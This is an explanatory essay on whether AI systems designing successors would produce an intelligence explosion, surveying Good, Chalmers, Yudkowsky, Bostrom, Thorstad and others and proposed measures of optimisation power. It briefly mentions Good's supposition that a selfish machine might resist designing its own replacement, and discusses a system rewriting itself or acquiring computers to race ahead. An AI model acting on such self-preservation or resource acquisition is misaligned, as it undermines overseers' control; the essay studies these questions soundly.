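# How hard it is for an intelligent system to design a more intelligent one, and why theory does not yet say

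## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. People may still do much of the work. Capability means how well the systems perform on some stated range of cognitive tasks. If the loop makes capability rise at an increasing rate, the result is usually called an intelligence explosion. But the loop could also just keep progress going at its old pace, or each round could yield less than the one before until the gains hardly matter.

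Which of these happens depends on how much time, labour and computation a system of a given ability (the designer) needs to produce one that surpasses it (the successor). It also depends on whether the next improvement takes less, the same or more of these resources when the successor becomes the designer. The new designer is more skilled, but the job may be harder, because the easy improvements have already been made and the system to beat is better. There is no accepted theory of how these two effects balance.

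The question also needs a minimum margin of improvement. If any improvement counted, each system could design a more intelligent one forever, but by such shrinking amounts that the total gain stayed small. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the margin as the gap between the first system more intelligent than any human and that system's creator, and requires every later system to surpass its own designer by at least as much.

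### Good's argument and the step it skips

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

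The first inference is reasonable, since it is nearly true by definition. The second does not follow, because even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or slow. An ultraintelligent machine might need fifty years and most of the world's computers to design a successor 1% better than itself. It would fit the definition and outdo every human engineer, but it would not cause an intelligence explosion. The premises also leave open whether the successor would find it easier or harder to design the next machine.

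Good considered cost, but only at the start of the chain. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that the first good-enough machine might cost $100,000,000. He expected the world to go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many, because he guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that matching a baby Newton might cost only a small percentage more. By 1965 he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as one with ordinary human ability.

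He offered these figures as guesses, and they cover only the first machine beyond the human level, which people would build. He gave no figures for later machines. In 1962 he did consider whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it does not. That bears on how intelligent the machines could eventually become, but it has little bearing on how fast they would improve, because each improvement could still be very hard to make even without a ceiling.

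Chalmers fills the gap by explicitly assuming that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that edits its own code. Good treated self-improvement as a fallback. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Self-improvement today is often more modest, with an AI agent editing its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model) but not the model itself. Such edits need few resources, and a round of them can take seconds. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects this loop to stop producing gains quickly if nothing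 else changes, because the harness is a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. A program can also rewrite itself without getting better at anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without needing to perform any better.

A system that designs a new system is a different case, and the one Good mainly had in mind. The successor may have a new architecture, new training data and new chips, and may share no code with its designer. Somebody has to train and test it, which may take months even if the design took an afternoon.

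The loop can also run through a company in which people and AI systems build the next model together. AI companies already work this way, and many recent writers place the loop there. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system, including its researchers, laboratories, computers and test procedures. Human involvement does not break such a loop. A company where people check everything may still carry most of the AI's useful ideas into the next model, while a highly automated one may carry over very little if the results fail their tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly uses "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

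This usage is so broad that almost any use of AI in a laboratory can look like recursion. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) contains a usable test, which is that improvement is recursive when the means of improving themselves improve. An AI system that makes a model cheaper to run has improved a product, but if the research process is no better afterwards, the next improvement will take at least as much effort. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) draws this contrast between ordinary research and research aimed at improving the research process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop.

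The distinctions matter because evidence about one arrangement transfers badly to the others. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the terms "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" used for everything from a model correcting its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. Nearly all of the work improves a system against a fixed outside standard. We can infer little from a harness that gains 5% overnight about how long a company needs to produce a new model. A company that releases models faster may simply have bought more chips. As Burtsev notes, progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and it can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it speed up.

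### The quantities involved

Anyone making a claim about an explosion has to specify what explodes. *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists this as the first component of such a claim, before the assertions that growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will bring a break in human history. Capability is the most natural candidate, but it always refers to some range of tasks. If a system improves greatly at mathematics and not at all at long-term planning, whether its capability has "doubled" depends on how one weighs the two.

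Optimisation power, a more abstract candidate, is how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards those that rank high on some ordering, whatever the task. Writers often express it in bits, with each bit halving the number of options left. A search that finds the single best of 1,024 equally likely options has exerted ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Neither capability nor optimisation power has an agreed scale.

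Compute is the amount of computation available for training, running and experimenting on AI systems. Efficiency is the amount of work of a given quality that a system does per unit of compute. Efficiency is different from capability. If an AI researcher becomes twice as efficient, a company can run two of them on the chips that used to run one, but each will be only as clever as before. Ord observes that recent models of an intelligence explosion often track efficiency, partly because this avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, so they actually describe an explosion of labour. Chalmers similarly separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and holds that either could in principle happen without the other.

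Generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helps to build. Ord illustrates it with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross that distance before it can be amplified again. In AI, he puts generation time at seconds for a redesigned harness, months for a better way to do a language model's main training run, and decades for a new chip-printing technology.

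### Three chains, ten generations

Suppose capability had a scale on which "10% better" meant something definite, and the first designer scored 100. In each of three chains of designers, the first successor is 10% better.

In one chain, the gains then halve each generation, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, which is how Chalmers pictures diminishing returns. In another, they stay at 10%. In the last, they grow by ten percentage points each generation, to 20%, 30% and so on, a pattern Ord uses for monthly growth.

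| Generation | Gains halve | Gains stay at 10% | Gains grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 121.0 | 132.0 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 133.1 | 171.6 |
| 4 | 119.9 | 146.4 | 240.2 |
| 5 | 120.6 | 161.1 | 360.4 |
| 6 | 121.0 | 177.2 | 576.6 |
| 7 | 121.2 | 194.9 | 980.2 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 214.4 | 1,764.3 |
| 9 | 121.3 | 235.8 | 3,352.2 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 259.4 | 6,704.4 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. But the chain with halving gains never gets past 121.4, while the chain with growing gains reaches 67 times its starting capability by the tenth generation. The early rows are much less informative because the first two columns are still close after two generations, at 115.5 and 121, and a rough test could easily miss the difference.

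The table shows growth per generation, but growth per year also depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes two years, all three chains need twenty years to reach the bottom row, and the steady chain grows by about 5% a year. Suppose instead that each system in the steady chain also works twice as fast as its designer, so that the first generation takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. (Chalmers uses the same numbers.) The gain per generation is still 10%, but the tenth generation arrives a day or two before the end of the fourth year. Mathematically, an unlimited number of generations fit into those four years, so capability would pass every finite level.

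That cannot be right as a forecast, and Chalmers notes that physics rules out extending the pattern indefinitely. The tenth generation would have to be designed, trained and tested in about a day and a half. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If the shortest possible generation time is three months, the steady chain reaches 259 after five and a quarter years. From then on it grows very fast, by 46% a year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

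Generation times could also lengthen, for instance if larger systems take longer to train and check. If each generation in the chain with growing gains takes 50% longer than the last (two years, three, four and a half), the chain needs more than 26 years to pass 259 and about 227 years to reach the bottom row. It is then far slower than the steady chain, even though it has the largest gains per generation. Shorter generations would bring the chain with halving gains to its limit of 121.4 sooner, but would not raise that limit.

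Designing each generation takes labour as well as time. Suppose the steady chain keeps to its two years per generation, but only because each generation uses twice the research labour of the one before. The tenth then needs 512 times as much labour as the first. Someone who watched only the capability scores would see regular progress. If people supply the labour, the chain stalls once the company can no longer find or pay enough of them. If AI systems supply it and their efficiency doubles every generation, the same stock of chips can provide enough labour, as long as the work needs no extra compute for experiments.

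Real chains will not follow such neat rules, and there are several kinds of evidence about what they do follow. Philosophers have argued over whether intelligence builds on itself, theorists have proposed measures and proved theorems about systems that design other systems, and economists have built growth models and studied how past research became harder or easier. More recently, experimenters have run small versions of the loop, AI companies have reported on their own use of AI in research, and forecasters have made numerical predictions.

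## Philosophical arguments about whether intelligence builds on itself

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow.
3. If so, superintelligence will soon follow, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

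He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their design ability, such as a war, a ban, or machines' lack of interest in building successors.

Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and that if unthinking evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Making a brain simulation more accurate would not make it cleverer than the brain, but a program or a learning algorithm can nearly always be improved.

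The third premise requires intelligence to build on itself. Each machine in the series must be more intelligent than its designer by a fixed margin, so some room for improvement is not enough. Chalmers derives this from the proportionality thesis, his assumption that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence.

The argument also works without a general notion of intelligence, for any ability with a numerical measure, such as programming. Suppose people can build a system 10% better at programming than they are, and a system 10% better at programming can always build systems at least 10% better at it than those its designer could build. Then each system can build one at least 10% better than itself, and ability rises a hundredfold in at most 49 generations. Chalmers calls such an ability self-amplifying. An explosion in programming would matter much less if other abilities,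 such as scientific reasoning, did not rise with it, and he considers it an open question how closely they would. He also admits that rescaling the measure, for example by taking logarithms, can make the argument fail, so he restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about whether any real ability behaves as the thesis says. The thesis does not have to hold exactly for the chain to reach superintelligence. If each percentage gain is 98% of the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%), the thesis fails at every step, but the chain still levels off at about 130 times its starting value. That is more than the hundredfold increase Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If each gain is 90% of the one before, the chain never gets past 2.7 times its starting value. After three generations the two chains are still close, at 1.32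 and 1.30 times the starting value.

### How good the evidence for proportionality is

Chalmers expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next gain well above 10%. He offers little direct evidence for this, and his one example is Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

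In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is a poor guide to whether proportionality would hold over many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could answer the second objection with the programming version, which starts and ends with the same ability. But then the example no longer fits, because it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything. And if Turing's designs were so much better than anyone else's, it is odd to call the difference in design ability small.

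Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible, higher levels might exist but be beyond the reach of human designers, or the gains might shrink with each generation. He takes the last possibility most seriously. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near a ceiling. He also argues that although gradual improvement might get stuck at a design that no small change improves, a designer can leap to a distant design that looks promising. These are reasonable points against a limit just above the human level, but they do little to show that the gains would not shrink.

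In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must be more intelligent than its designer by a fixed margin. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such machines are possible, as Chalmers accepts. He thought that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

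Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain probably limits how far training can go. AI design may well be different, since a designer can change the successor's "brain" as well as what it learns. But that difference has to be established separately, because Good's wording fits both cases equally well.

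### Self-improvement as an investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI system, or a population of them, uses some of its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it think more, and it can use some of the extra thinking in the same way. Yudkowsky calls the gains from this process returns on cognitive reinvestment.

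He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, a reaction dies out. The physicists let k reach 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return can therefore produce gentle growth or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

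Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI. If the return is well below 1, even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one, and building them is not worth the cost. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If it is far above 1 and comes quickly, there is an intelligence explosion, which is what he expects. One of his reasons comes from human evolution. Another is that people benefited from farming, science and computers but could not use those gains to build themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. AI systems can make that kind of improvement to themselves, so their growth curve should lie well above the human one. This is a good reason to expect more from AI than from past human research, but it does not establish how much more.

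Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its return curves, meaning functions that link total investment to output, and state which curves it thinks past observations rule out. Someone would then put all the curves into a common model and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step would be to weight the possible curves by their simplicity, update on the historical record, and calculate the probability of an intelligence explosion. He hoped this would answer a few yes-or-no questions roughly, without giving a detailed timetable. Even the early steps would be useful, because someone who thinks that improvements get harder to find would have to specify how much harder, and in what units.

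The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known formula for the problem, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimisation power needed for one unit of improvement. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which produces an explosion. Once the system does nearly all of its own design work, doubling its intelligence doubles optimisation power and halves recalcitrance, so it improves four times as fast. Thorstad reports that on Bostrom's model intelligence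 doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Those figures fit a case in which human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months and the system starts out contributing as much as the humans.

Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each further unit must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind Moore's law was growing steeply, and that a chip's capacity is not the same as a system's intelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* also found the case for a fast takeoff weak, because spare hardware and unused training material could each give a system a sudden boost only once. The commenter concluded that the argument has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

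The formula gives no forecast by itself, because neither of its inputs has a unit. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* describes a search through every reference to optimisation power in the index of Bostrom's book. The search found the term defined only in terms of recalcitrance and the rate of change, a definition the post calls empty.

Suppose a laboratory's system gains ten points on a test in each of two years, with 100 researchers in the first year and 200 in the second. If we measure effort by headcount and improvement by test points, recalcitrance has doubled, from 10 researcher-years per point to 20. But if the 100 newcomers were beginners who together did the work of ten experienced people, recalcitrance has only risen from 10 to 11. We could work out the value of the newcomers' work from the improvement it produced only if we already knew how hard that improvement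 was. The result also depends on how test points relate to intelligence. If every ten points represent a doubling of intelligence, the second year's gain was twice as large as the first, so recalcitrance measured by headcount has not changed.

### Whether the returns have to diminish

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion would need growth far beyond what the evidence supports. In the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version he called them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

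He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler does not change what is left, so AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human ones. Bottlenecks would also limit progress, because if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

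Thorstad also compares the growth of hardware with the growth of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

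This is a strong objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law. It is weaker against Chalmers, whose thesis is about how a designer's intelligence relates to its successor's, not how much an extra transistor adds to intelligence. The 33-million-fold increase is also only about 25 doublings. Without a unit of intelligence, nobody can say whether computers became 33 million times more intelligent, 25 times, or something else.

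The fishing comparison is incomplete in a similar way. Thorstad points out that even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds, but a small gain in the designers' ability compounds too, and we can't tell from the comparison which effect is larger. The argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Yudkowsky notes that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. Any single bottleneck is therefore unlikely to stop progress forever, but each could still delay it for a long time.

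The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives an example in which self-improvement speeds up growth very little. In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power and in the quality of algorithms came with roughly linear growth in playing strength. He supposes that designing machines is similar, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, intelligence would then have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

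Suppose, for example, that a machine's intelligence grows each year by the base-2 logarithm of its current level. A machine with 1,024 units of intelligence would improve by ten units a year, and one with 2,048 units would improve by eleven. The first doubling would take about 97 years and the next about 177. The machines would keep getting better at improving themselves, but each doubling would take longer than the last, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

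Felten's example refutes Good's "unquestionably", but it is much weaker evidence that the real curve is logarithmic. The inputs in chess were computing power and better algorithms, and a designer's intelligence may have a different effect. Each equal step on the chess rating scale also multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the straight line partly reflects the scale. Felten finds diminishing returns "very plausible" given complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computation, but says "we can't know for sure".

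The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers what might produce such a curve. If some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others and a thinker can tell which, the thinker will pursue the best ones first, and progress will slow sharply once only poor ones remain. But the post notes that this model to a large extent "assumes the conclusion", because it starts from the steep drop in promise that it is supposed to explain.

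Other forum writers have tried to formalise a "hard intelligence hypothesis", the view that designing more intelligent systems gets harder faster than the designers get better. One way is to give every designer the same amount of time and define its successor as the most capable system it can produce in that time. A designer that produces nothing better counts as its own successor, so capability never falls. The aim is to find an upper limit on how fast capability can rise along the chain of successors. The definitions are clear enough, but they allow capability either to stall or to grow explosively, and we would need measurements of real designers to tell which happens.

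### Designers and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, rejects the assumption in the debate so far that design ability belongs to a system alone. In a summary from his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and says the environment is currently the bottleneck. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. A better brain alone would therefore achieve little, and Chollet expects progress to continue linearly, as Mind Matters (2018) reports.

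Chollet also argues that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives worlds without any pattern the same weight as ours, which is full of patterns. A simple rule that estimates a coin's bias from past tosses does well with any biased coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. He argued that humans are general in this practical sense, which is why they, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

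On culture, Yudkowsky points to the board game Go. Human masters learn from other masters and from a vast store of past games, and the program AlphaGo also began with those games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero played against itself for three days and reached a level far above any human.

This refutes the argument from the theorem. The Go example is less decisive, because the rules of the game allow every new idea to be tested with very little compute or time. A system that designs its successor has to build it and see how well it works, which takes much more of both. Chollet has not shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but where tests are slow, the environment may well determine how fast systems improve.

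In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things like tools. Human intelligence has not changed much, so most of modern engineers' advantage over ancient ones must come from techne. If designing AI depends mainly on techne, a more intelligent system might still have to build up tools and know-how before it could design a much better successor. But AI systems that share tools and results with one another could develop these themselves.

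The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single system could race ahead of everyone else. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and the exchange was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, which Hanson had not confirmed, no one agent makes more than a tiny fraction of the world's progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-level AI would not change that. On this view, AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole economy, with machines gradually doing more of it.

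Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about where growth would happen than about whether it would speed up. Yudkowsky's best reply is that a system that can rewrite its own software or acquire existing computers does not have to wait for new factories. How far ahead it could get depends on how much it could improve without new hardware or other people's discoveries, and neither of them had a measurement of that.

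In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson also argued that intelligence is growing anyway, through rising IQ scores and cultural development, and would eventually reach any level. Chalmers replied that at three points per decade, IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years. That would be a large change, but far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

Argument alone has ruled out the strongest claims on both sides. Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable, and an explosion is not impossible just because every intelligence depends on its surroundings. Philosophers have also identified the relation between a designer's ability and its successor's as the one that matters, but they have not worked out what form it takes. Their arguments give no reason to expect a chain of successors to stop at 2.7 times its starting ability rather than pass a hundred times.

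## Attempts to measure optimisation power

Bostrom's ratio would be more useful if optimisation power had a unit. The best-known proposal for one predates Bostrom's book. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the idea that a powerful mind hits small targets in large spaces of possibilities. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla, only a minute fraction would make a car, and even fewer would make one at least as good as the Corolla. The smaller this second fraction, the more optimisation must have gone into the result.

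The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a prior, meaning the probability that each outcome would have if nothing were optimising. We add up the prior probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and convert the total to bits:

Optimisation power in bits = −log₂(prior probability of an outcome at least as good)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the best one scores 10 bits and the second-best scores 9, because two outcomes are at least that good. An outcome halfway up the ranking scores 1 bit, and the worst scores zero.

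The measure has some attractive features. It needs only a ranking of outcomes, so nobody has to decide how much better one is than another. It uses the same unit for chess moves and for cars. Scores on independent tasks add up, so a target of 1 in 4 (2 bits) and another of 1 in 8 (3 bits) make a joint target of 1 in 32 (5 bits). A month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate exact scores for most real problems, but he considered the definition a good ideal for practical methods to approximate. The measure has difficulties even where we can calculate the score exactly.

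### Faults in the bits measure

Adding 1,024 bad outcomes to a list of 1,024, with all of them equally likely, raises the best outcome's score from 10 bits to 11, although the optimiser did nothing more. The effect is more extreme in larger spaces. In the comments on *Optimization*, Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to the centre of a space. If each coordinate can take 1,024 values, the answer scores 10 bits in one dimension and 1,000 bits in a hundred dimensions, but the method in both cases is to set every coordinate to zero.

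The prior matters just as much. If the best of the original 1,024 outcomes had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway, achieving it would count as only 2 bits of optimisation. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post, points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A sensible prior should reflect that difference, but choosing one requires already knowing which outcomes are hard to achieve, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

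In AI design, the choice of prior could change the score greatly. Any working program gets a very high score if the prior covers random strings of code, but the same program might get only three bits if the prior covers the ideas an experienced researcher would try first. Progress along a chain of designers could therefore seem to speed up or slow down depending on whether we update the prior as the designers improve.

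The score also ignores the time and compute used. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, objected that the best algorithm by this standard is usually exhaustive search. A program that tests all 1,024 outcomes and keeps the best gets 10 bits, and so does one that goes straight to the answer. When the same objection came up in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware. A machine that will be destroyed in a year then scores zero if its search would take longer than that. This works, but it makes the score depend on the deadline.

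Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more basic objection. A tiny target in a huge space can be easy to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope to follow. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared finding the number that must be added to x to make z with finding a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. If a random guess has the same chance of success in both tasks, they have the same score in bits. But the first takes only subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves every case of the second quickly.

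Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem, the optimisation power exerted on it and the intelligence used are three different things. His example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued that Kasparov's performance should be compared with Deep Blue's rather than the programmers', because the programmers made an effort once while the program exerted optimisation power in every game. Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a very high score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

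The reply clarifies the definition, but to understand self-improvement we still need to know how the programmers' work relates to the program's performance. Deep Blue could exert optimisation power without being able to design a better chess program.

To account for the resources used, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by them, which would make intelligence efficient optimisation. Simple division works poorly because bits are logarithms. Suppose one designer reaches 10 bits after testing 1,024 designs, and another reaches 20 bits after testing 2,048. Both get the same number of bits per test, but the first has done no better than blind guessing, which would need about a million tests to match the second.

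It is also unclear whose resources to count. One commenter on *Optimization* thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he would probably get no further than a litter, even though his ability would be the same. A score based on outcomes therefore cannot distinguish a better designer from a better-equipped one, which is another form of Chollet's point about surroundings.

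Armstrong raised a different problem. The number of bits does not reflect how good a solution is. An AI system might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he did not think such a system should be feared. In the example with 1,024 outcomes, the best one scores 10 bits whether it is 1% better than the second best or a hundred times better.

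Some commenters thought this was a strength. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The further gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, not because the system is weak. To convert bits into improvement, we would have to know the value of solutions at each level of the ranking, and nobody knows this for AI designs.

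### Scores based on utility

An obvious response is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A score for optimisation power should therefore stay the same if we double every utility or add 50 to each.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries several scores of this kind. The setup includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. One formula measures utility relative to the worst outcome and calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share.

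This formula gives strange results. Suppose again that there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, with one worth 0, 1,022 worth 1, and the best worth 1,022. Achieving the best outcome scores only 1 bit, because it accounts for half of the expected utility. If it were barely better than the ordinary outcomes, it would score almost 10 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus a million that has no chance of happening also raises the best outcome's score from 1 bit to almost 10. The post rejects the formula because it is so sensitive to the worst outcome, but wrongly says that adding such an outcome would lower the score.

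Another method, from John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities so that maximising utility becomes a problem about information. But each unit of utility then counts as one bit, so measuring the same preferences in units half as large doubles the score.

The sequel to the post also covers Alex Altair's 2012 suggestion to divide the gain in expected utility by its current level. The result depends on where the utility scale puts zero. A rise from 100 to 110 is a gain of 10%. If we add 900 to every utility, the preferences stay the same, but the rise is now from 1,000 to 1,010, or 1%. For the same reason, calling a successor "10% more intelligent" requires a scale of intelligence with a meaningful zero.

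In that sequel, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, asked what a good score would have to look like. They listed six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
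4. An action that does not change expected utility scores zero.
5. An action that leads to higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

They added an informal seventh condition, that the score should be "interesting" and "not weird". The score should give some insight that is hard to get from the utilities directly, as Shannon's measure of information gave insight that was hard to get from probabilities directly.

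Yudkowsky's bits satisfy only the second, third and sixth conditions. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The first action is better but gets the lower score, about 0.58 bits compared with about 0.79 for the second.

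The main result is that a score meets all six conditions only if it has this form:

Score = (expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / unit

The unit can depend on the default distribution and on the preferences. It could be, for example, the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If those outcomes are worth 0 and 100, an action that raises expected utility from 40 to 55 scores 0.15, and it would score the same under any other utility function that represents the same preferences.

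The proof starts from the sixth condition, which makes an action's score the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes them. The fifth condition then requires these outcome scores to rank every possible gamble in the same order as the utilities do. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition fixes the zero, so only the unit is left to choose.

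A score with all six properties is therefore just expected utility with a new zero and unit. The result is weaker than a strict impossibility theorem, because "interesting" has no formal definition and a cleverly chosen unit might still be useful. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard it as moderately strong evidence that no score can meet all seven conditions.

The fifth condition is also questionable if we want to measure difficulty. Buying twice as many chips might improve a company's next model more than an algorithm that took a year to find would. The purchase would then score higher under this condition.

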